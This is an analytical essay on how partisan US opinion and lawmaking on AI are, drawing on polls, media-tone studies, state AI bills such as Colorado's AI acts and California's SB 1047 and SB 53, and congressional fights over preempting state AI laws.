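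In a Pew survey in March 2025, only two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The new administration had little record by then, which suggests that many people were reacting to the change of president itself. But Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, so Democrats who wanted stricter rules had another reason to lose confidence.

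Views of AI companies moved in the same direction as views of the government, though less than half as far. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, the shares were 53 percent and 65 percent. A new president does not replace the companies' managers, so these views should have stayed the same if people cared only about who runs the government.

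A small model shows how much the change of president would have to explain. Let g be the party gap, counted as positive when Democrats are more worried. Suppose that g consists of a lasting party difference, c, and an effect, e, that changes sign with the president's party:

**g under a Republican president = c + e**

**g under a Democratic president = c − e**

The lasting difference is then the average of the two gaps, and the effect of the White House is half the distance between them.

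| Worry | Gap under Biden | Gap under Trump | Lasting difference (c) | White House effect (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government can't regulate AI effectively | −16 (2024) | +13 (2026) | −1.5 | 14.5 |
| Companies won't develop AI responsibly | −1 (2024) | +12 (2026) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | −13 (2023) | +1 (2025) | −6 | 7 |

With two gaps and two unknowns, the model always fits perfectly, so it can't prove that the White House caused the change. It also assumes that nothing else happened between the surveys. But if the explanation is right, the parties have almost no lasting disagreement about whether the government can regulate AI, and Republicans have a lasting tendency to be somewhat more concerned about AI in general.

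Which party holds the White House can't explain all of these views. Concern about AI rose sharply in both parties from 2021 to 2023, all while Biden was president. Control of the White House also doesn't directly explain why Democrats trust the European Union more than Republicans do. In March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, far more than trusted the United States, compared with a third of Republicans. Democrats may prefer the EU's stricter approach to AI or simply like the EU more. They didn't trust foreign governments in general, since 73 percent of them distrusted China to regulate AI, as did 81 percent of Republicans.

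### Why did views of AI companies change too?

Democrats may have come to see AI companies as the president's allies. Axios reported that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in the 2024 Harris poll of corporate reputations, and 12 points higher in the 2026 poll. The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that the technology industry had looked progressive for a decade, but that nearly all the AI companies had now shifted to the right.

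He named Anthropic as the exception. Its gap was only 1 point in 2026, after it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contrast with OpenAI would make sense if partisans judge a company partly by its relationship with the president. But this compares only two companies, and OpenAI's chatbot is much better known. Harris also measures reputation as a score, so OpenAI's 12-point gap does not mean that 12 percentage points more Republicans than Democrats like the company.

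### Why do polls disagree about the size of the gap?

Several polls have found hardly any difference between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* that AI was still a relatively nonpartisan issue. Other polls have found gaps of more than 20 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (September 2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

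How far apart the parties appear depends largely on what pollsters ask. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) found in *Views of AI and data centers* that 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both questions are about wanting more rules, but saying the government has done too little also means criticizing the people in charge. A Republican who likes Trump may want more regulation but hesitate to criticize his administration.

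The rest of the difference could come from the six months between the two polls or from how the pollsters recruited respondents. Russell and colleagues surveyed registered voters who had signed up to an online panel, while Annenberg used a panel built by random sampling.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
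| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | There should be more regulation | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | AI will be bad for the US | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | AI will be bad for society | 43% | 37% | 6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

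The party gap also depends on which effects of AI people consider. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life in two surveys in 2026. On medical research, 57 percent of each party expected AI to have a positive effect. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect negative effects on privacy and children's online safety (by 9 points each), employment (16 points) and the environment (21 points). Answers about AI and the environment partly reflect the parties' older division over environmental policy. When the question is general, people choose which effects to consider, and many probably think of ones on which the parties agree.

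Earlier polling found a smaller partisan gap on AI's environmental effects. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, reported that in 2025, 37 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans thought AI would do the environment more harm than good. Because EPIC and Annenberg asked different questions, the difference between EPIC's 9-point gap and Annenberg's 21-point gap doesn't prove that the parties have moved apart.

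A poll's answer options also affect its results. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. In July, another YouGov poll put the national figure at 63 percent, with 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. The answers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" added up to 100 percent in May but 89 percent in July, which suggests that the July poll also let people say they were unsure. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the public had become calmer.

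Some polls report net favorability, the favorable share minus the unfavorable share, which makes the parties look further apart. Russell and colleagues found that AI had a net favorability of +17 among Republicans and +2 among Democrats, a gap of 15 points. But a group's net figure rises by 2 points when 1 percent of its members switch from unfavorable to favorable, so if both parties had the same share of undecided people, the gap in favorable opinions would be 7.5 points.

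It is hard to say whether the 24-point gap in YouGov's September poll reflects its wording or a real change. The phrase "very serious" picks out people with strong worries, who may be more partisan. YouGov also reports independents separately, while Pew counts those who lean towards a party as its supporters, which makes Pew's party groups less committed on average.

Surveys that repeat the same questions give the best evidence of change, and Annenberg surveyed largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. The partisan gap on whether AI would be bad for the country narrowed from 7 points to 5, and the gap on whether the government had done too little narrowed from 24 to 22. Neither change is meaningful, so the parties do not seem to have moved apart on these questions in the first half of the year. They may have done so later, as the midterm campaign went on.

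Individual opinions were less settled than these totals suggest. People's answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two Annenberg surveys, so their spring answers explained about 41 percent of the variation in their answers four months later. That is far more than party explained, but many people could still have changed their minds or answered without much thought.

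### Neither party had won the public's trust

Before the midterm campaign, polls found that neither party had an advantage on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March, 20 percent thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19 percent thought Democrats would. Another 33 percent thought neither party was adequate, and 24 percent saw little difference between them. Three months earlier, Russell and colleagues had found Republicans ahead by 25 percent to 23. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

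In the September New York Times/Siena poll, by contrast, 82 percent of voters chose a party. The campaign may have helped some of them decide, but a change that large in six months would be surprising. People who would rather reject both parties may still name one when a pollster presses them. Pressing people to choose can therefore make AI look like a more partisan issue than it is for most voters.

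### Liberal news outlets were negative first

Voters' views of AI did not follow the tone of their own side's press. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* describes a 2023 study by Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere of more than 7,500 articles from May 2019 to May 2021. The researchers used software to count the emotional words in each article, subtracted the percentage that were negative from the percentage that were positive, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

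Liberal-leaning outlets, such as The New York Times and The Washington Post, wrote about AI more negatively than conservative-leaning ones, such as The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. The researchers attribute this to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI would worsen racial, gender and income disparities. Coverage became more negative after a police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020. But Amazon, IBM and Microsoft restricted police use of their facial recognition software the next month, so journalists also had new events to report.

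Yet in November 2021, six months after the last of these articles, Republicans were the more worried party. If voters had absorbed the tone of their side's newspapers, Democrats would have been more worried. Perhaps few people were paying attention. According to Gottfried and colleagues, only 26 percent of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI as late as December 2022, compared with 48 percent in February 2026. Zaller's theory would predict that messages have little effect when most people never receive them.

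Liberal criticism of AI may have reached more Democrats as interest grew, which could help explain why their concern kept rising after 2023. It can't explain most of the earlier increase, because Republican concern rose just as much. The study is also a limited guide to partisan messages. Counting emotional words doesn't show whether an article supports or opposes AI, and The Wall Street Journal may be more positive because it covers AI as a business story.

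### Does party matter more than age, sex or education?

On general questions about AI, people's views usually differ less by party than by age or sex. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, between Democrats and Republicans, women and men, the youngest and oldest adults, and people with a four-year degree and those who did not go beyond high school. It doesn't show which group is higher.

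| View | Party | Sex | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for society (Gottfried and colleagues) | 6 | 7 | 13 | not reported |
| AI is very risky for society (Eom and colleagues) | 2 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| Companies should fund AI research (Eom and colleagues) | 4 | 15 | 13 | 21 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 22 | not reported | 4 | not reported |

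Party has the largest effect only on the question about the government. Education hardly affects whether people consider AI risky, but it strongly affects whether they support research. Graduates may see the same dangers as everyone else but expect more of the benefits.

Comparing the youngest adults with the oldest makes age look more important than it is, because it leaves out everyone in between. In the Pew survey on AI's effect on society, age explains about 1 percent of the variation in answers, if the four age groups are equal in size. Sex explains about half of 1 percent, and party slightly less. Age, sex and party are therefore all weak predictors of what a particular person thinks.

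Poll results conflict on whether young people are more worried about AI than older people. In the NBC poll, AI's net favorability was below −40 among both men and women aged 18 to 34, and slightly positive among men over 50. Gottfried and colleagues and Eom and colleagues also found that young adults were the most negative. But in YouGov's May poll, adults under 30 were the most optimistic age group, and Russell and colleagues found that younger Americans viewed AI more favorably. Both of those polls rely on people who sign up to take surveys online, and the young people who sign up may be unusually comfortable with technology.

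Axios suggested that the growing worry among Democrats partly reflects the anxieties of young people, who lean left. This effect is probably small. Pew found that between 2021 and 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 24 points among adults under 30 and by 16 points among those 65 and older. If the share of young adults were 10 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share of older adults 10 points lower, age differences would have raised concern among Democrats by only 0.8 points more than among Republicans (0.1 × (24 − 16)).

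Views of AI differ more by how much people use it than by any of these characteristics. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. That 25-point difference is five times the gap between the parties on the same question. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Party is unlikely to explain the difference, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 50 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans used chatbots.

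## Why did some early state AI laws pass with both parties' votes?

A year after Colorado's party-line vote on insurance algorithms, some Republicans who had opposed that bill voted to restrict facial recognition. Jacobson and colleagues tried to explain such differences in voting by combining their survey of state legislators with a close study of four state laws from 2019 to 2022. They identify four "partisan triggers," features of a bill that can start a fight between the parties.

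Whether a bill divides the parties depends partly on how supporters define the problem. Supporters who complain that an algorithm discriminates by race join an argument the parties have had for decades, but neither party has an old position to defend when the complaint is that nobody can see how the algorithm works. The choice of policy tool also matters, because a Republican who accepts a duty to inform people may reject new powers for a state agency. The choice of witnesses matters because legislators can easily tell which side is theirs when business groups face civil rights groups at a hearing, but not when the witnesses are professors. The last factor is the policy subsystem that the bill joins.

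Because AI is used in so many fields, a bill's supporters can often choose which field to present it under. Jacobson and colleagues use the term subsystem shopping for the search for the field with the most favorable politics. It resembles venue shopping, in which advocates choose between institutions, such as a court and a legislature. In subsystem shopping, advocates can stay in the same legislature and present a bill about courtroom software as a bill about government technology.

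### What did state legislators want?

In December 2021, the researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take their survey. About 2 percent responded, a total of 129 offices in 44 states, and none were in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
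| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

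The parties differed most on AI in policing and defense, where they already disagreed, and hardly at all on social media recommendations or self-driving vehicles. On regulation in general, they differed mainly about its form. Among Republicans, 8 percent wanted to leave regulation to industry, while 53 percent preferred less formal government oversight.

The survey had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it can measure these differences only roughly. Even if the people who replied were a random sample, the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 46 points. The evidence that the parties agreed on starting to regulate now is weaker, because a survey this small would probably not have detected a true gap of 15 points.

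Legislators also ranked seven kinds of people and organizations by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, but on AI's ethical and social effects, legislators in both parties ranked academics second on average.

### Four laws in three states

| Law | Main problem | Tool | Prominent witnesses | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
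| Idaho 2019, pretrial risk scores | Secrecy | Public access to documents | Bail industry in favor, defense lawyers against | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019 and 2021, hiring | Privacy, then racial bias | Consent, then reports on race | None in the 2019 House committee | Bipartisan, then some Republicans against |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Racial and other discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Insurers against civil rights groups | Party-line |
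| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including bias | Pause on purchases, interim rules | Academics in favor | Mixed among Republicans |

Pretrial risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Idaho's bill, sponsored by the Republican representative Greg Chaney, at first required proof that the software behind these scores was free of bias. Another legislator denied that such bias existed, and the state's association of criminal defense lawyers objected that the existing bail system was unfair to poor defendants. The bill narrowly made it out of its House committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement to prove the software was free of bias and kept the transparency requirement, with no exception for trade secrets.

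Supporters also moved the bill away from criminal justice. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm Idaho had used in Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. That example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it shifted the issue to how the state uses software on its citizens.

The bill also had a powerful business ally, the American Bail Coalition, which helped draft it. This trade group represents companies that insure bail, which lose customers when judges use risk scores to release more people without it. Republicans could therefore regulate a technology at the request of an established industry. Jacobson and colleagues argue that industries disrupted by AI can create coalitions between the parties, since Republicans who listen to business may hear businesses asking for rules.

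In Illinois, a second, stronger bill on AI in hiring drew some Republican opposition. In 2019, legislators required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. The House committee heard no witnesses and held no debate on that bill. Two years later, a new bill required employers who relied only on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report those candidates' race and ethnicity to the state. A Republican representative promoted it as a small burden with no fee or certification, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

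The earlier agreement may have concealed different goals. Republicans could accept a consent rule because it implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while Democrats could accept it as a first step. Mary Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notification might give employers cover to use AI systems without preventing discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues call such agreement a "pseudo-consensus," which may break down when someone proposes the next step.

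Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued about whether insurers discriminated by race and whether the market or the government should correct any discrimination, then voted along party lines.

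Six academics testified for a bill to restrict facial recognition. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. The people who would use the technology disagreed among themselves, and the association of police chiefs supported a pause on new purchases. The bill also covered schools, which made it harder to treat as a vote for or against the police.

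### How much can four laws explain?

The facial recognition law applied a strong tool to policing, and racial bias was one of the arguments for it, yet it still won Republican votes. A single trigger is evidently not enough to divide the parties. But the framework doesn't assign weights to the triggers. If each is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. The researchers examined only a few, and they already knew how the votes had turned out.

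They also studied only enacted laws. If party conflict killed other bills, the laws that passed would make AI look less partisan than it was. They left out laws that only promoted AI or set up a study, and they omitted an Alabama facial recognition law partly because they could not get enough records. Bipartisan votes may also need less explanation than the framework implies, because many state legislatures pass most of their bills by wide margins.

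A study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 by political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues included bills that failed. Parinandi discussed the results with Grossmann (2025) in *Making AI policy*. Democrats were more supportive of bills to protect consumers or equal opportunity, while the other bills, many of which promoted economic development, showed no clear party pattern. This supports the idea that a bill's purpose matters. But the results can't distinguish transparency bills from racial bias bills, because either could count as consumer protection.

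### How have the parties voted since 2024?

Most state AI bills cover narrower subjects than those that attract national attention. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. Of these, 320 concerned deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings), while only 33 were broad consumer protection bills and about a dozen concerned AI safety.

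The table covers several of the more ambitious bills and one to set up a task force. Where only the total vote is known, it gives the minimum number of votes each party must have cast in favor, based on the seats it held. Members who were absent or did not vote count as not in favor.

| Bill and vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI act, House, 2024 | 39 of 46 | 2 of 19 |
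| Colorado AI task force, Senate, 2024 | 21 of 23 | 7 of 12 |
| California SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | 46 of 62 | 2 of 17 |
| California SB 53, Senate, May 2025 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Texas AI act, House, April 2025 | at least 58 of 62 | at least 84 of 88 |
| New York RAISE Act, Senate, June 2025 | at least 36 of 41 | at least 17 of 22 |
| Colorado replacement act, both chambers, 2026 | at least 57 of 66 | at least 25 of 34 |

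Colorado's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) had the features that Jacobson and colleagues associate with conflict. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses that used such systems for important decisions, such as hiring, were expected to assess the risks, let people appeal, and report any discrimination to the attorney general.

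LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that party explained about 49 percent of the variation in House members' support for the act. The Senate was less divided by the end. It passed its own version 23 to 11, then approved the House's amended version 28 to 7. Since Democrats held only 23 seats, at least five Republicans must have voted for the final act.

In the same session, legislators created a task force to study AI. Most Republican senators supported it, according to LegiScan, and party explained only about 15 percent of the variation in support. The contrast fits the survey, in which Republicans preferred softer forms of oversight, because a study doesn't commit anyone to a rule.

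Texas also narrowed its AI bill before passing it. Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed broad duties to prevent discrimination, much like Colorado's, and businesses and conservative groups objected. The version that passed in 2025 mainly banned a few intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. Unequal outcomes alone would not prove that a developer had intended to discriminate. The House approved this version 146 to 3. The bill now addressed less divisive problems and regulated them in a less divisive way, so the vote can't show which change mattered more.

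The bipartisan support for New York's RAISE Act is harder to explain. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Despite these strong restrictions, the state Senate passed it 58 to 1, and the somewhat more divided Assembly passed it 119 to 22. The bill did not center on racial bias, which may have helped. It also passed in the last days of the session, when New York legislators vote on hundreds of bills and have little time to debate each one. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

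### California Democrats against each other

SB 1047 was a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the final version would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

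The votes on SB 1047 give only limited support to Kohler and Klaus's (2024) description of it as a bipartisan bill. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records a 32–1 vote in the state Senate in May. Seven senators did not vote and Democrats held 32 seats, so the total alone doesn't prove that any Republican supported the bill. In a June committee vote of 8 to 0, recorded in Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), all three Republicans abstained. In August, only two Assembly Republicans voted yes.

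Opposition grew even as Wiener weakened the bill. CalMatters (2024) reported, for example, that amendments removed a proposed state office for advanced AI. The final Senate vote was 30 to 9, with eight more opponents than in May. The amendments can't explain this increase, since a weaker bill should have drawn less opposition.

Lobbying is a better explanation. An early committee analysis listed nine trade associations as opponents of SB 1047, but no individual AI developers. About 40 organizations supported the bill, most of them AI safety groups or small technology companies. By August, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all publicly opposed or criticized it. Jacobson and colleagues had expected AI developers to become better organized, though in this case their lobbying divided Democrats from one another as well as from Republicans.

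In the Assembly, 16 of the 62 Democrats voted against SB 1047 or did not vote. Not voting had the same effect as voting no, because a California bill needs a majority of all seats, not just of the votes cast. Party explained about 28 percent of the variation in support for the bill, well below the figure for Colorado's act. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and eight other California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto it. Some worried that it would discourage companies from releasing downloadable models. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated AI models according to their size and cost instead of how people would use them.

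After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Wiener drew on their work for SB 53, which MultiState describes as largely a transparency law. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about their safety practices, but does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model.

An early vote count can be misleading if the bill later changes, as SB 53 did. California Legislature (2025) lists the 37 senators, including all ten Republicans, who voted for the bill in May, when it dealt mainly with protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency rules in July. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 8 in September, so at least five senators had switched from yes to no.

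SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 to 7, with fewer opponents than SB 1047, which had passed by 48 to 16. Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. Its softer requirements probably helped, but Anthropic also endorsed the bill, and the experts' report gave Democrats a version they could expect Newsom to sign.

### Why did Democratic governors resist?

Other Democratic governors besides Newsom also restrained Democratic legislators. In 2024, Connecticut's Senate passed a bill that closely resembled Colorado's act, after the sponsors in the two states worked together. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) reports that the bill died in the House because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act but soon pressed legislators to change it.

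Parinandi told Grossmann that Democrats had become more hesitant to regulate an industry they hoped to attract. A governor may have more to lose than a legislator if AI companies take jobs and investment elsewhere. If so, a politician's office can matter as much as party. But governors' objections also attract more attention, since one veto can stop a bill that most legislators support.

In Colorado, the dispute among Democrats delayed the 2024 act. In May 2025, Kiowa County Press reported that Polis had joined the Democratic attorney general and the mayor of Denver in asking legislators to act before their session ended. The legislators failed to agree, then tried again in a special session in August.

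The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that those negotiations collapsed, leaving only a bill to postpone the act. Some Democrats voted against the delay, including Representative Brianna Titone, who had cosponsored the bill when it was meant to do more. Titone blamed large technology companies for refusing to accept any liability. The Democrats who wanted strong rules were resisting a compromise with their own party's leaders as well as with industry.

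### How Colorado's second law won Republicans over

In May 2026, Colorado legislators voted to replace the 2024 act with a weaker one. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reports a combined vote of 91 to 7 in the two chambers. The new bill required businesses to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Those people could then correct false data and ask for a human to review the decision. The bill dropped the duty to analyze systems for discrimination and gave companies 60 days to fix a violation.

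This is close to a controlled test of the framework, because the same state was dealing with the same kinds of decisions two years later. The bill used a softer tool, and witnesses no longer split between business and civil rights groups. After six months of private negotiations, both the ACLU of Colorado and the state chamber of commerce supported it. Labor unions were less satisfied. The head of the Colorado AFL-CIO said the bill did not protect workers properly but conceded that it might be the best available.

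But a no vote would also have had a different effect in 2026. In 2024, it was a vote to keep AI largely unregulated, but now it would have kept the stricter act, which was due to take effect at the end of June. Republicans could therefore vote for the new bill because it removed rules, while Democrats could vote for it because it kept some. Lisa Frizell, the leader of the Senate's Republican minority, supported the replacement and told CBS News that the old act was driving technology companies away (*Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*).

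Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat who wanted people to be able to sue over harmful AI decisions, promised to return with a stronger bill in 2027. Republicans who supported the 2026 replacement, which removed rules, would then have to decide whether to add some.

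## How partisan is the US Congress on AI?

In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. Two years later, the news site NOTUS concluded that views of AI in Congress largely followed party lines. But the magazine Newsweek scored the same Congress and found the parties close on most AI issues. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) found no clear link between members' ideology and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

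| | NOTUS | Newsweek | Roe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | September 2026 | January 2026 |
| Members scored | About 255 | 537 | About 385 |
| Evidence | Statements, bills, members' replies | Votes, bills, statements | Statements |
| Scale | Critical, mixed or positive | 1 to 5 in five areas | 0 to 100 |
| Party split | Strong | Only on data centers | None on awareness of AGI |

### One Congress, three scorings

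NOTUS classified nearly 70 percent of Republicans as positive towards AI and fewer than 15 percent as critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and fewer than 15 percent were positive. By the formula used for voters, party explains roughly 30 percent of the variation in whether a member was positive. That share is lower than in the Colorado House's vote on its 2024 act, but far higher than in most polls of the public.

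These figures leave out more than half of Congress because NOTUS could not find enough material on those members. Politicians who rarely talk about AI may have weaker or less partisan views on it, in which case the figures exaggerate the split.

NOTUS also asked members whether they agreed with their label. It moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected, so the original share of critical Democrats must have been almost 70 percent. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned of a possible "revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI, but then sent a statement that also praised AI's innovations. The only Republican office to request a change wanted a more positive label. The final categories therefore partly measure how members want to appear. Some Democrats may have feared losing donations from the AI industry, while others wanted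 to protect consumers without sounding hostile to technology.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scale from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. On national security, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4 because both parties wanted to compete with China, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

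If scores within each party had a standard deviation of 1 point, party would explain about 41 percent of the variation on data centers and 6 percent on national security. If the standard deviation were half a point, party would explain 20 percent of the variation on national security, even with the same small gap between the parties.

Roe used one AI model to find members' public statements and another to score them, then compared the scores with ratings of each member's ideology. The first model found no substantial quotes for 151 members. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and Roe lists ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent.

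The people on this list drew different conclusions from the same expectation. Roe describes nine of the ten Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans worried mainly about losing a race with China. The sample is only twenty people, and Roe warns that the models' scores are noisy. One reader pointed out that a politician can express concern about a danger and still vote against every bill to reduce it.

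Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, later counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The total is much higher than Roe's, partly because a member can worry about a catastrophe without expecting AGI, and partly because members had had ten more months to speak. Amram checked nearly all of an AI model's grades for senators but fewer for representatives, so the comparison between the chambers is less reliable.

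All three results can be right, because they measure different things. For example, a Republican might want faster permits for data centers and mandatory tests for powerful models, and often talk about AGI. NOTUS might call this person "mixed" or "positive". Newsweek would give a high score on data centers and a low one on safety, and Roe would record a high awareness of AGI.

NOTUS's single label may also reflect disputes that already followed party lines. Sponsoring a bill to preserve state AI laws counted towards "critical", and writing an article in favor of easier permits for AI infrastructure counted towards "positive". A member's views on preemption or data centers could thus determine the label for their view of AI as a whole. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes Democrats as generally favoring heavier rules and both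 parties as internally divided, which fits all three scorings.

### What can a 99–1 vote hide?

Preemption allows a more direct comparison of the parties, because members of both had to respond to the same proposals. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the tech right wants one federal law to replace the states' rules and argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China. But the issue doesn't fit neatly with either party's principles, since Republicans have often defended states' rights and Democrats have often preferred national standards.

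In May 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, nearly along party lines, but few members were voting mainly on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known about the moratorium and opposed it as a violation of states' rights.

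In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it could block state laws to protect children and musicians. Tennessee had recently passed a law against AI imitations of artists' voices. Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then decided the exceptions were too weak and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in trying to remove the moratorium. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

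That vote did not mean that 99 senators opposed preemption, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Removing it required 51 votes if every senator voted, and Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats. If all 47 were opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The other Republicans could not then save the moratorium, and voting to keep it would only have exposed them to criticism. NOTUS suggests that the proposal had become so unpopular that Senate Republicans had almost no choice.

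The same recorded vote could therefore have occurred with anywhere from 4 to 52 Republican senators opposed to the moratorium on principle. Party explained about 85 percent of the variation in senators' real preferences if the number was 4, but only about 1 percent if it was 52.

Senators can also reject a proposal without agreeing on an alternative. Some Republicans wanted a shorter moratorium or more exceptions, while many Democrats wanted strict federal rules as well as state ones. The House's 409–2 vote for the Take It Down Act is better evidence of consensus, because members of both parties voted for a specific rule. The act combats the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

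### From the defense bill to the courts

Republican leaders were soon looking for another bill to carry preemption of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which would have meant opponents had to vote against military funding to stop it. President Trump supported the plan.

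Several Republicans opposed adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said it should stay out. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption a subsidy for large technology companies and wanted states to remain free to protect children and restrict data centers. Most Democrats were also opposed, and congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill. Because the dispute ended in negotiations rather than a vote, we don't know how many Republicans would have rejected it.

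Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and he criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, as DeSantis pointed out, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to act.

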